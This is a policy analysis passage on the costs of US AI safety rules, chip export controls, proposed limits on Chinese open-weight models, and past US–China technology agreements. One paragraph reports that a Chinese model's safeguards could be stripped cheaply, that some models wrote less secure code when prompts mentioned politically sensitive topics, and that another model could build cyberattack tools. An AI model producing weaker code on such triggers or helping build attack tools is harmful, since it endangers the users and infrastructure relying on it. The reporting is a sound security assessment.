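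Estimates for the state laws are even weaker. Rinehart asked several chatbots to read the RAISE bill and estimate the hours a frontier company would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate is about $560,000. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, which used the same method on other rules, calls compliance-cost estimates in general "notoriously unreliable". There is no reason to trust a chatbot's guess more than an official's. New York has since narrowed the RAISE Act, capping penalties at $1 million per violation and delaying enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

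Published estimates for California's SB 53 are hard to find, but its cost to a large laboratory is probably similar, because legislators based both laws on what laboratories already did. According to CSIS, the state bills that passed mirrored industry practice, while the heaviest ones failed. The main bill to fail was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required annual independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, with fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $300 million of computing, a first fine could have reached $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. Illinois's new law goes further than California's in one respect by requiring outside evaluation.

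Paperwork, then, is a minor expense for the companies at the frontier, but delays could cost them much more. If a new model would bring in $6 billion a year, a month's delay would postpone about $500 million of sales, which is hundreds of times the Future Society's estimate for the largest model. The real loss would be smaller because customers would keep paying for the previous model.

### What a 30-day wait would do to the lead

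How much a testing delay reduces the American lead depends on what the developer does while it waits. Suppose, for illustration, that an American laboratory completes a new model every six months and a Chinese competitor matches each one six months after its completion. A new rule then makes every American release wait 30 days for testing. The table shows the remaining lead, in months, when each model is released.

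| | Work on the next model continues | It stalls for one week of each wait | It stops for the whole wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st model | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3rd model | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 6th model | 5 | 3.75 | 0 |

If work on the next model continues during each one-month delay, every release comes a month late, but the delays do not add up. The laboratory's public lead shrinks by one month in total, and its researchers stay as far ahead as before. If work stops, each delay also pushes back every later model. The sixth model would then come out after 42 months instead of 36, on the same day the competitor matched it.

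Real testing should be much closer to the first case. The chips and most of the researchers can work on the next model while officials examine the last one. Some work will stall, because testers' questions often go to the people who know the model best, and a model that fails may need retraining. A rule that also kept a company's own staff from using an untested model would slow developers more, since laboratories use their newest models to help build the next ones.

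Delays can also grow when models have to wait their turn for testing. If officials need 30 days per model and can test only one at a time, they can handle about 12 a year. If five laboratories each submitted three models a year, officials would receive 15, and the wait would grow by roughly three months every year. To keep the total delay to 30 days, the government needs enough testers, a legal deadline after which the company may release the model anyway, or both.

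The example assumes that the competitor's speed does not depend on American releases. If Chinese developers learn partly by distilling released American models, a later release slows them too, and the lead shrinks by less than a month. A matching 30-day wait in China would leave the lead at six months in all three cases.

### Whether rules favour the largest laboratories

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that "the biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI", by which he meant gaps between attackers and defenders and between a few companies and everyone else. Testing and licensing rules that only rich, closed laboratories could satisfy would widen those gaps. But in the same speech Delangue asked for stronger global standards on incident disclosure, with mandatory sharing of the full record of what an agent did.

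Meta objects to coordination. Mark Zuckerberg argued that every laboratory already has the incentive and the legal liability to train its models safely, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He added that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, without asking anyone else to do the same. This example only partly supports his argument, because it suggests that companies will sometimes delay voluntarily but also that a large developer can withstand a delay much longer than 30 days.

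Lawmakers usually address the fear that safety rules will entrench large developers by exempting small ones. SB 53 does this with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. A start-up that adapts an existing model for hospitals will fall far below both. The European Commission's plans to simplify the AI Act would similarly extend the lighter documentation requirements for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

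Thresholds recreate the French problem in a milder form. A company with revenue of $490 million has a reason to stay below $500 million, though a weak one if compliance costs only about a million dollars. A bigger problem is that computing power is an imperfect guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 was trained with about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, below California's threshold, although it was among the most capable models of its time. A threshold low enough to cover every dangerous model would also cover more small developers.

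Exemptions by size also do little for openness. Even a large company cannot withdraw weights it has published or monitor their users, so a rule that requires it to do so amounts to a ban on open release. The best protection for open developers is therefore in how legislators word the duties. Slater (2026) reports in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that open developers in California pointed out where bills wrongly assumed that one company controls a model from development to use, and won changes that preserved the bills' safety aims. Slater adds that this took legal and technical expertise that many open-source projects lack. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* goes further and proposes a legal safe harbour for American developers of open-weight models.

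The risk of entrenchment seems real for licensing and for heavy testing requirements without exemptions, but it is small for the disclosure laws that states have actually passed.

### China's own rules

Chinese developers have for years faced stricter pre-release rules than American developers. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard called for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and check their models' answers. The tests cover discrimination and privacy, among other things, but political content comes first. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

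A second set of rules, in force since September 2025, requires providers to put a hidden mark in the file data of AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a visible mark on any of this content that could mislead people. Online platforms must look for these marks and flag content that seems to be AI-generated.

Registration delayed some early products. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, when the first approvals came through. That five-month wait is much longer than any Washington has proposed. Chinese developers still stayed within about seven months of the American frontier on average and built the strongest open-weight models.

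The rules may have slowed Chinese companies, but nobody can observe how fast those companies would have moved without them. The Interim Measures exempt research and services that are not open to the public in China, so a laboratory can train its next model while the last one awaits approval, and can publish weights for developers abroad. This matches the case in the 30-day example in which work continues. China's experience is therefore decent evidence that a country can require approval before public release and still have a fast-moving AI industry. It is much weaker evidence about rules on training itself, or about tests for dangerous abilities, which take different skills from checking a chatbot's political answers. Chinese developers have complained more about the shortage of advanced chips caused by American export controls than about these rules.

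## Whether export controls slow American innovation

The United States first restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking technology to China in October 2022. It later extended the rules to more countries, less advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The technology think tank ITIF (2025) accepts the case for keeping such chips from the Chinese military, but calls cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Chip controls mainly affect the companies that supply AI developers, whereas safety rules apply to the developers themselves, so the controls can affect chipmakers and AI laboratories differently.

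### How controls could hurt or help

Critics argue that designing a chip costs about the same however many copies the company sells, so each sale lost to export controls leaves less money for the next design. If the Chinese customer then buys from a Korean or Chinese rival, that money pays for the rival's research. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* adds that companies in third countries may also avoid American suppliers because they fear that Washington will restrict sales to them next.

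Defenders of the controls answer that chipmakers often don't lose the sale. Demand for advanced AI chips has exceeded supply for several years, so a chip refused to a Chinese buyer could go to an American one. In 2025, some senators proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer scarce chips to American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia opposed it, saying that its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of chips, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Defenders also argue that American AI laboratories benefit when their Chinese competitors have less compute, even if Nvidia earns less.

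Much of this dispute depends on whether chipmakers have spare capacity. If they do, an export control eliminates a sale, but otherwise it mostly changes who gets the chip.

### Sales and profits

The most careful evidence on American suppliers comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper by economists at the New York Fed and elsewhere. It studies what happened when BIS put a Chinese organisation on one of its control lists. The best known of these is the Entity List, whose members can receive controlled American goods only under a licence that BIS usually refuses.

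The economists matched the listed organisations to their American suppliers and looked at share prices around the dates of 250 listings between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 suppliers. They then compared the suppliers' financial accounts, from three years before a listing to three years after, with those of American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated effect |
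|---|---|
| Share price, within 20 days | 2.5% lower |
| Revenue | 8.6% lower |
| Employees | 6.6% fewer |
| Cash flow | lower by 20% of its average |
| Operating profit | lower by 25% of its average |
| Capital spending | no significant change |

The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion in total. Suppliers also gave up more business than the law required. They ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and formed 60–68% fewer new ones, perhaps because they feared that a buyer would resell to a listed company. Three years later, they had not replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. The listed Chinese companies did find new suppliers, mostly in China. They also bought more from foreign companies outside the controls, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking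 machines, which could sell to them for years before the Dutch government restricted its exports.

These results are convincing on profits, but the size of the effect is less certain. The $130 billion measures losses that investors expected, not money the companies had already lost. In their analysis of company accounts, Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 suppliers whose share prices reacted more to a later listing than to the first, which biases the sample towards strong effects. The results were similar but noisier when those suppliers were included. The data also end in 2022, before the boom in demand for AI chips.

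The AI boom more than made up for the sales Nvidia lost to export controls in 2025. On 9 April the US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use, was unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next. Yet its revenue in that next quarter was $46.7 billion, 56% more than a year earlier. For the year to January 2026 it was about $216 billion, up from $130 billion the year before.

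Nvidia suffered one of the largest losses any company has reported from an export control and still grew by two thirds in a year. The $4.5 billion charge suggests that American customers gained little at first, since Nvidia had few other buyers for the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Over time, the factory capacity and memory that would have gone into H20s could go into chips for other customers. Most of the companies in the New York Fed study did not have other customers waiting to buy, as Nvidia did.

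### Research spending

Lower profits need not mean less research, because a company can cut dividends or jobs instead. The largest published estimate of a cut in research comes from ITIF's model of a complete break with China. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, calculated that American companies would lose about $77 billion of chip sales in the first year. South Korean companies would gain $21 billion, EU companies $15 billion, Taiwanese companies $14 billion, Japanese companies $12 billion and mainland Chinese companies $9 billion. American research spending would fall by 24%, or $14 billion, according to *Semiconductor Export Controls*, Quantum Zeitgeist's summary of the model.

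There is some reason to doubt the 24% figure. American companies made roughly half of the world's $631 billion in chip sales in 2024, so $77 billion is also about 24% of their sales. The estimate seems to be based on the assumption that research falls in proportion to revenue, which is what critics of the controls need to prove. It also describes a far more complete break than the actual controls, which still allow most ordinary chips to be sold to most Chinese buyers. ITIF receives some of its funding from technology companies, including chipmakers, which have an interest in looser controls, and this is another reason to check the assumptions.

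CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the research budgets, patents and earnings calls of 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries from 2017 onwards. It found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. Nvidia's research spending rose from about $13 billion to more than $18 billion in the year the company lost most of its Chinese sales.

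A study of this kind can miss a real effect. The chip industry was growing quickly for other reasons, and its research budgets might have grown even faster without the controls. Some allied companies in the sample may also have gained customers that American companies lost. The New York Fed study does not resolve this question either, because its main results cover capital spending, such as factories and equipment, rather than research.

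Good evidence shows that export controls reduce many suppliers' profits, but the claim that they have reduced American chip research still rests only on models and plausible reasoning. Washington would therefore be unwise to count on much extra research if it loosened the controls in a bargain with Beijing.

### Satellites: losing customers in friendly countries

The harm may appear only after the periods these studies cover. Critics often point to what happened to American satellite makers after 1999, when Congress began to treat their products as weapons.

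In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed seconds after take-off and killed people in a nearby village. Loral led a review of the accident and gave Chinese engineers a report on its likely cause without first getting a licence. A committee of the House of Representatives later concluded that Loral and another American manufacturer, Hughes, had passed on knowledge that could improve China's missiles. Both companies eventually paid millions of dollars to settle the government's charges. (The launches were also part of a wider bargain over Chinese missile sales.)

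In 1998 Congress moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's controls to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999. American manufacturers then needed an arms-export licence to sell a television satellite, even to a NATO ally, and often needed government approval to discuss technical details with a foreign customer or insurer. The rules also covered individual components, so a European satellite with one American part on the list could need US government approval too. The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, responded by marketing satellites without such parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

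Industry groups blamed the change for a steep fall in American sales. The Aerospace Industries Association said that the US share of the market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. It estimated that American manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009.

But the association's comparison begins four years before the rules changed, so it includes any decline that was already under way. The telecommunications industry also crashed soon afterwards, and European manufacturers were merging and becoming stronger competitors. Customers ordered perhaps only 20 large commercial satellites in a typical year, so three contracts could move a country's share by 15 percentage points.

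In a survey that the US Air Force and the Commerce Department published in 2007, American space companies attributed about $590 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to the controls. That is less than a third of the association's figure, although the companies had every reason to emphasise their losses. But they could not count customers who never asked them for a bid, so the true loss may lie between the two figures. The controls clearly lost American manufacturers some business, but the claim that they caused most of the fall in market share is much weaker.

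A January 2013 law allowed the president to reverse the change. Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in late 2014, but the ban on sending them to China remained. By then, foreign manufacturers had spent 15 years competing under easier rules.

Controls on exports to friendly countries caused much of the avoidable damage. They did little to keep technology from China but gave customers a reason to avoid American parts. The chip rules of October 2022 were aimed at China and so carried less of this risk. The Biden administration's rules of January 2025 came closer to repeating the mistake, because they sorted nearly every country into three tiers of access to advanced chips. The Trump administration withdrew them in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

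### Encryption: a weak product that came home

In the early 1990s the United States also treated strong encryption as a munition. A 1992 compromise let software companies easily export certain ciphers if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and an attacker without it can try every possible string. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. American companies could freely sell software with 128-bit keys at home, where trying every key would take 2⁸⁸ times as many guesses as for a 40-bit key.

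Because of US export controls, Netscape made a version of its browser with 128-bit encryption for Americans and one with 40-bit encryption for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted by the weaker version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit cipher in three and a half hours with about 250 machines.

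Companies warned that foreign customers would turn to foreign encryption products. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 such products in 35 countries in 1999, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits on ordinary commercial products, so nobody can say whether the forecast would have come true. But American companies still dominated the markets for browsers and operating systems at that point, so any commercial loss had been too small to dislodge them.

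The controls did more lasting damage to security. Engineers had built the weak "export" ciphers into the common standards for secure websites, and many servers still accepted them long after the law changed. In March 2015 researchers described the FREAK attack, in which someone who could intercept a connection tricked the browser and the server into using a 512-bit export key. (This was a different type of key, which needs more bits for the same strength.) Breaking one took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. Roughly a third of secure websites with valid certificates were vulnerable when the researchers announced the attack. They included the public website of the National Security Agency, which had favoured the original limits.

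A weakened chip such as the H20 does not create the same danger, because American companies have no reason to use it. Limits on software and online services are a closer parallel, since a company may struggle to keep two groups of customers apart, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

### How far controls have held China back

An export control that costs Nvidia money may still be worthwhile if it protects the American lead. If it does, it should limit how much compute Chinese developers have. Epoch AI found in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in its sample of large AI clusters was in the United States and about 15% in China.

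Estimates of China's own chip production suggest that it would struggle to close the gap without imports. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would produce about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia that year. It expected the figure to fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was improving its chips faster and making more of them.

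The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, tried to isolate their effect by comparing possible policies for the AI chips that factories would make in 2026. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would get between 21 and 49 times as much new computing power as China. With unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200, a chip several times as powerful as the H20, the advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would buy, or how well developers can use the faster, less precise arithmetic that newer chips offer.

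Real policy falls between these cases. The US government has changed which chips it allows companies to sell to China, partly in trade negotiations. Smuggling also weakens the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries' data centres.

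Chinese developers describe a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In December 2025, DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model said that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI put a massive amount of compute into next-generation research, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

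Such statements could partly be pleas for state support or looser controls, but those motives do not easily explain a technical report in which a developer admits its model's weaknesses. Controls are not the only cause of the shortage. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, Chan also pointed to limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even without controls, Chinese laboratories would probably have had less compute than American ones.

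Some critics think the policy has backfired. A Lawfare article argues that three years of chip restrictions "did not open a durable Chinese gap" and may have sped up its narrowing. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China turned to cheap, near-frontier open-weight models in response to constraints that came largely from US controls. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* warns that the controls have led Beijing to redouble its subsidies for Chinese chipmakers, which could one day produce something better than the American technology they were denied. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, cites some statistical evidence for this worry from a study which found that US controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations.

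The gap might have narrowed further without the controls, so its narrowing does not prove that they failed. It does show that they cannot maintain a large lead in models by themselves. For example, the Chinese company Zhipu is on the Entity List, but an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

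Export controls have widened the gap in compute between the United States and China much more than the gap in model quality. This is probably because a laboratory short of chips can still improve its models with better methods or by distilling a stronger model, but it needs more chips to serve millions of customers or run many experiments at once. The controls seem to have put the United States some months ahead at most, and perhaps given it a larger advantage in how widely its companies can offer their best models. They have also given China a stronger reason to stop depending on American suppliers, an effect that may take a decade to judge.

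### Limits on Chinese models in the United States

Restrictions can also keep Chinese AI out of American products. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open-weight models, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed the idea. Nearly 200 American startups and their backers warned the administration in a letter that a ban would put hundreds of young companies out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin's *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (2026) reports that they asked for targeted safeguards instead.

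On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed narrower measures. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) lists their main recommendations. The government would test Chinese models systematically and bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An "AI bill of materials" would list the models in a product for buyers, and a national programme would develop American open-weight models. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the bar on federal work would allow waivers in a few cases.

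The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. But the committees' evidence suggests that models are often easier to replace. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the delivery company DoorDash told investigators it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one embedded in a larger system could take six months to replace.

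Startups use these models mainly because they are cheap. ITPro lists DeepSeek's V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text by which companies charge for AI) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5.00. That comparison exaggerates the saving, because V4 Flash is a small model and GPT-5.5 was a flagship. In Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), a MiniMax representative said the company's M3 model did repetitive coding work well at about a tenth of the cost of the leading models.

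Daniel Yue, a professor at Georgia Tech, estimated that a complete ban on Chinese open models would cost customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between competing models, about $2 billion more a year. He put the cost to the whole American economy at between $3 billion and $12 billion, according to Sputnik Brasil's *EUA avaliam banir modelos chineses de IA aberta* (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post. Yue stressed that these were approximations, because models that companies run on their own servers are hard to track. Chinese models handled roughly 60% of American companies' usage on OpenRouter in July, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), but OpenRouter is probably a poor sample because a marketplace for switching models attracts customers who care about price. Steve Hou of the research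 company Silicon Data thinks that use of Chinese models in the United States as a whole is still limited and that a ban would have little direct effect.

The chairmen's proposal would cost much less than a complete ban, but it could still be expensive for some companies. The startup Polsia cut its AI bill from $1.2 million a month to $100,000 by switching to Chinese open-weight models. A company with the same bills might do a tenth of its work for the federal government. Moving only that tenth back to American models would raise its costs by about $110,000 a month, but if it could not separate the work, it would have to move everything and pay $1.1 million more a month. A startup with no federal or infrastructure customers would have no new obligation.

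Restrictions could also change what companies do beyond what the rules require. Washington banned DeepSeek from government use in October, and experts told The Star that software and cloud companies might avoid Chinese models as a result (*Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models*, 2026). Similarly, American exporters in the New York Fed study dropped Chinese customers that no rule required them to drop.

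The case for restrictions rests on security, and parts of it are strong. Bot Mutiny notes the committees' finding that someone could remove most of the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for about $4,400, cutting its refusals of harmful requests from about 95% to 3–6%. Independent researchers also found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. The insecure code is a good reason to keep an untested model out of a power station's control software. The removable safeguards are a weaker reason to limit what American companies use, because a criminal can download the same model regardless of the rules for federal contractors.

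A ban would also be awkward to enforce. The Atlantic Council asks how it would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or one that an American company ran on its own servers. The problem had already arisen with the coding tool Cursor, whose maker built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

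How much restrictions on Chinese models would hurt American startups depends largely on whether American alternatives exist when the rules take effect. The top American open-weight model was tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models. If Washington restricts Chinese models before that changes, affected startups will have to choose between a weaker open model and a more expensive closed one. Kimi K3 already costs nearly as much as mid-range American models, so startups may lose less by switching even if American open models do not improve.

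## What earlier US–China technology bargains achieved, 1979 to 2024

Since opening diplomatic relations in 1979, Washington and Beijing have exchanged promises about joint science, missile exports, the inspection of American goods in China, hacking, forced technology transfer and, from 2023, AI. None of these bargains required American companies to slow their research or change a product. When American companies did lose business, it was mostly because Washington used their sales to reward or punish Beijing.

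### Joint science since 1979

On 31 January 1979, Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping and President Jimmy Carter signed an agreement to cooperate in science and technology. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) describes it as one of the first agreements between the two governments after they established relations. It was a general framework under which government agencies wrote their own protocols. *Renewed US-China science pact advances cooperation, despite tech wars* (Zhang, 2024) puts the number of protocols at nearly 100.

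Each side gave the other access to its scientists, data and research sites. American laboratories were far ahead in 1979, but China offered what American researchers could not get at home, such as rich fossil beds and very large groups of patients. In the best-known project, American and Chinese health researchers followed almost 250,000 pregnancies in China. The women had taken folic acid in about half of them. In the northern region, where defects such as spina bifida were most common, women who took the pills around the time of conception had about 80% fewer affected pregnancies. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* also credits the agreement with breakthroughs in environmental technology and palaeontology, and with encouraging universities to work together.

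Compliance needed little formal checking because an agency could see whether its partner shared data, and could stop cooperating if it did not. According to China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), China has probably gained more from the agreement over the years, but the United States can now benefit because China leads in several fields.

The two governments usually renewed the agreement every five years. When it came up for renewal in August 2023, the Biden administration offered only a six-month extension, then another in February 2024, the South China Morning Post reported. The second extension ran out before the negotiators finished. On 13 December 2024 they signed a five-year renewal, backdated to 27 August, with new provisions on researchers' safety, dispute resolution and equal access to data.

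The new version of the science and technology agreement is much narrower. A State Department official told reporters that it covered only basic research between the two governments, and gave earthquake sensor data as an example (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) notes that it excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies, and the US government counts AI among them. Officials who wanted to swap methods for testing AI models would therefore need a separate agreement, or would have to argue that testing a model is different from developing one.

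There is little sign that the agreement hurt American industry. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Applauds the Extension of the Science and Technology Agreement* (2024) welcomed the renewal on behalf of more than 270 companies. Critics worried instead that joint research would help China's military or expose American inventions to theft. The agreement's narrower scope was meant to address these concerns.

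### Missile restraint in return for satellite launches

In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, voluntary guidelines against exporting missiles that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. China was not a member, but it wanted to earn money by launching American-built satellites on its rockets, and it needed Washington's permission for each launch. Three American presidents used that permission to bargain over Chinese missile sales.

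*Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1996 Congressional Research Service report, describes the first two bargains step by step. In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions because Chinese companies had sold Pakistan technology for the M-11, a short-range missile. The sanctions blocked exports to China of fast computers, missile technology and satellites for launch. In November Secretary of State James Baker announced in Beijing, with no Chinese official beside him, that China intended to observe the guidelines. In February 1992 he received a written promise, which neither government published at the time, and the United States lifted the sanctions in March. By December American analysts had reportedly seen about two dozen M-11s in Pakistan.

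In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed new sanctions on 11 Chinese aerospace organizations, and satellites were again the main American export affected. The American manufacturers Hughes and Martin Marietta lobbied hard for an exemption. In October 1994 the two governments signed a joint statement in which the United States agreed to lift the sanctions and China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying a 500 kg payload 300 km.

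That phrase settled a technical dispute. An early press report had put the M-11's range at about 290 km, just under the limit, but a missile flies further with a lighter warhead. The 1994 wording covered the combination of load and range that the missile could achieve, whatever its seller advertised. However, China had promised only to stop exporting missiles, while both rounds of sanctions had been about missile technology. In June 1995 the press reported a CIA finding that China had shipped missile parts to Pakistan within the previous three months. Reports of Chinese blueprints for a Pakistani missile factory followed in 1996.

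In the third bargain, on 21 November 2000, China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of goods that would need an export licence. Less than an hour later, the State Department said it would waive sanctions for past sales and resume processing applications to launch American satellites in China, as Scoblic (2000) reported in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*.

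The two sides soon disagreed about contracts that Chinese companies had signed before the promise. On 1 September 2001, nine months after the promise, the United States sanctioned a Chinese metallurgical company for selling missile technology to Pakistan, which in effect blocked satellite exports for two years. Washington had not approved any satellite for launch since the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Make No Progress in Missile Talks* (2001). China published its export rules in August 2002, 21 months after promising them and two months before a summit with President George W. Bush. By April 2004, the Bush administration had sanctioned Chinese companies on ten occasions for weapons-related sales, according to Kan's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2004).

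The United States could check China's compliance only through its own intelligence, which worked better for missiles than for know-how. As of 1996, the US government had not officially found that China had exported any complete missile above the limit since a sale to Saudi Arabia in 1987. The lack of a finding is weak evidence of restraint. Most American intelligence agencies reportedly believed that more than 30 M-11s were at a Pakistani air base, but their photographs showed only the crates. Officials also had a reason to avoid a formal finding that whole missiles had arrived, because it would have forced the president to impose much heavier sanctions.

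Officials faced a similar choice in 1996, after a Chinese state company sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets, which can be used to enrich uranium. The sale was worth about $70,000, but the penalties under American law could have affected Boeing's and Westinghouse's far larger business in China. The director of the CIA thought Chinese officials had probably approved the sale, while the Commerce and Treasury Departments argued the proof was too weak. Washington imposed no sanctions and accepted a new promise from China.

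Blocking launches hurt both sides. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that China had launched no commercial satellites since 2000. Some American manufacturers lost Chinese business, in addition to the sales they lost in friendly countries because of the 1999 licensing rules. The net loss to American industry is uncertain, because other launch companies, some of them American, may have gained customers.

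The bargains did have some lasting results. China's export rules of 2002 included a control list modelled on the international one, and China applied to join the regime in 2004, although the members did not admit it. But sales continued, and the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, updated in 2015, counted 18 occasions since 2009 on which the Obama administration had sanctioned entities in China for weapons proliferation.

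### Visits to see where exports went

The United States sometimes sells China powerful machines for civilian use if it can confirm that they stay with the buyer. American officials visit the buyer to check where each machine is and how it is being used. The congressional watchdog GAO (2004) described this as a post-shipment verification check. These visits to Chinese buyers began after Clinton's Beijing summit in June 1998, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the hundredth visit about two years later.

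But Chinese officials often obstructed the visiting inspectors. In April 2004 the two commerce ministries agreed on procedures for visits and a way to discuss problems. China would let the inspectors in, and the United States expected to approve more exports of advanced goods in return, according to the U.S. government's *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004). By October the visits had become more routine, an American official said in USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). The Commerce Department's inspector general still concluded that the checks in China and Hong Kong needed to improve, according to a U.S. Department of Defense report.

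The arrangement had no fixed penalty for delay, and by 2022 the Chinese government was again holding up visits. On 7 October 2022, the day that Washington announced its first broad controls on AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) changed its rules so that a government's refusal to cooperate could put a company on the Entity List. BIS set two deadlines:

1. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS asks for it, BIS begins to put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods.
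2. If the government prevents the check for another 60 days, BIS begins to move the company to the much stricter Entity List.

BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List that day and took nine off, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. The best known of the 31 was the memory-chip maker YMTC. The second 60 days started immediately for organisations already on the list. In December BIS removed 27 entities after confirming they were genuine, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*.

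So a threat achieved in about ten weeks what the 2004 understanding no longer could. It probably worked because it targeted individual Chinese companies, which could avoid the penalty by admitting inspectors and so had a reason to press their government to allow the visits. China was also relaxing its pandemic restrictions by December, which may have made visits easier to arrange. Passing a check did not guarantee access to American technology. BIS put YMTC on the Entity List that month because it feared the company would transfer such technology to Huawei.

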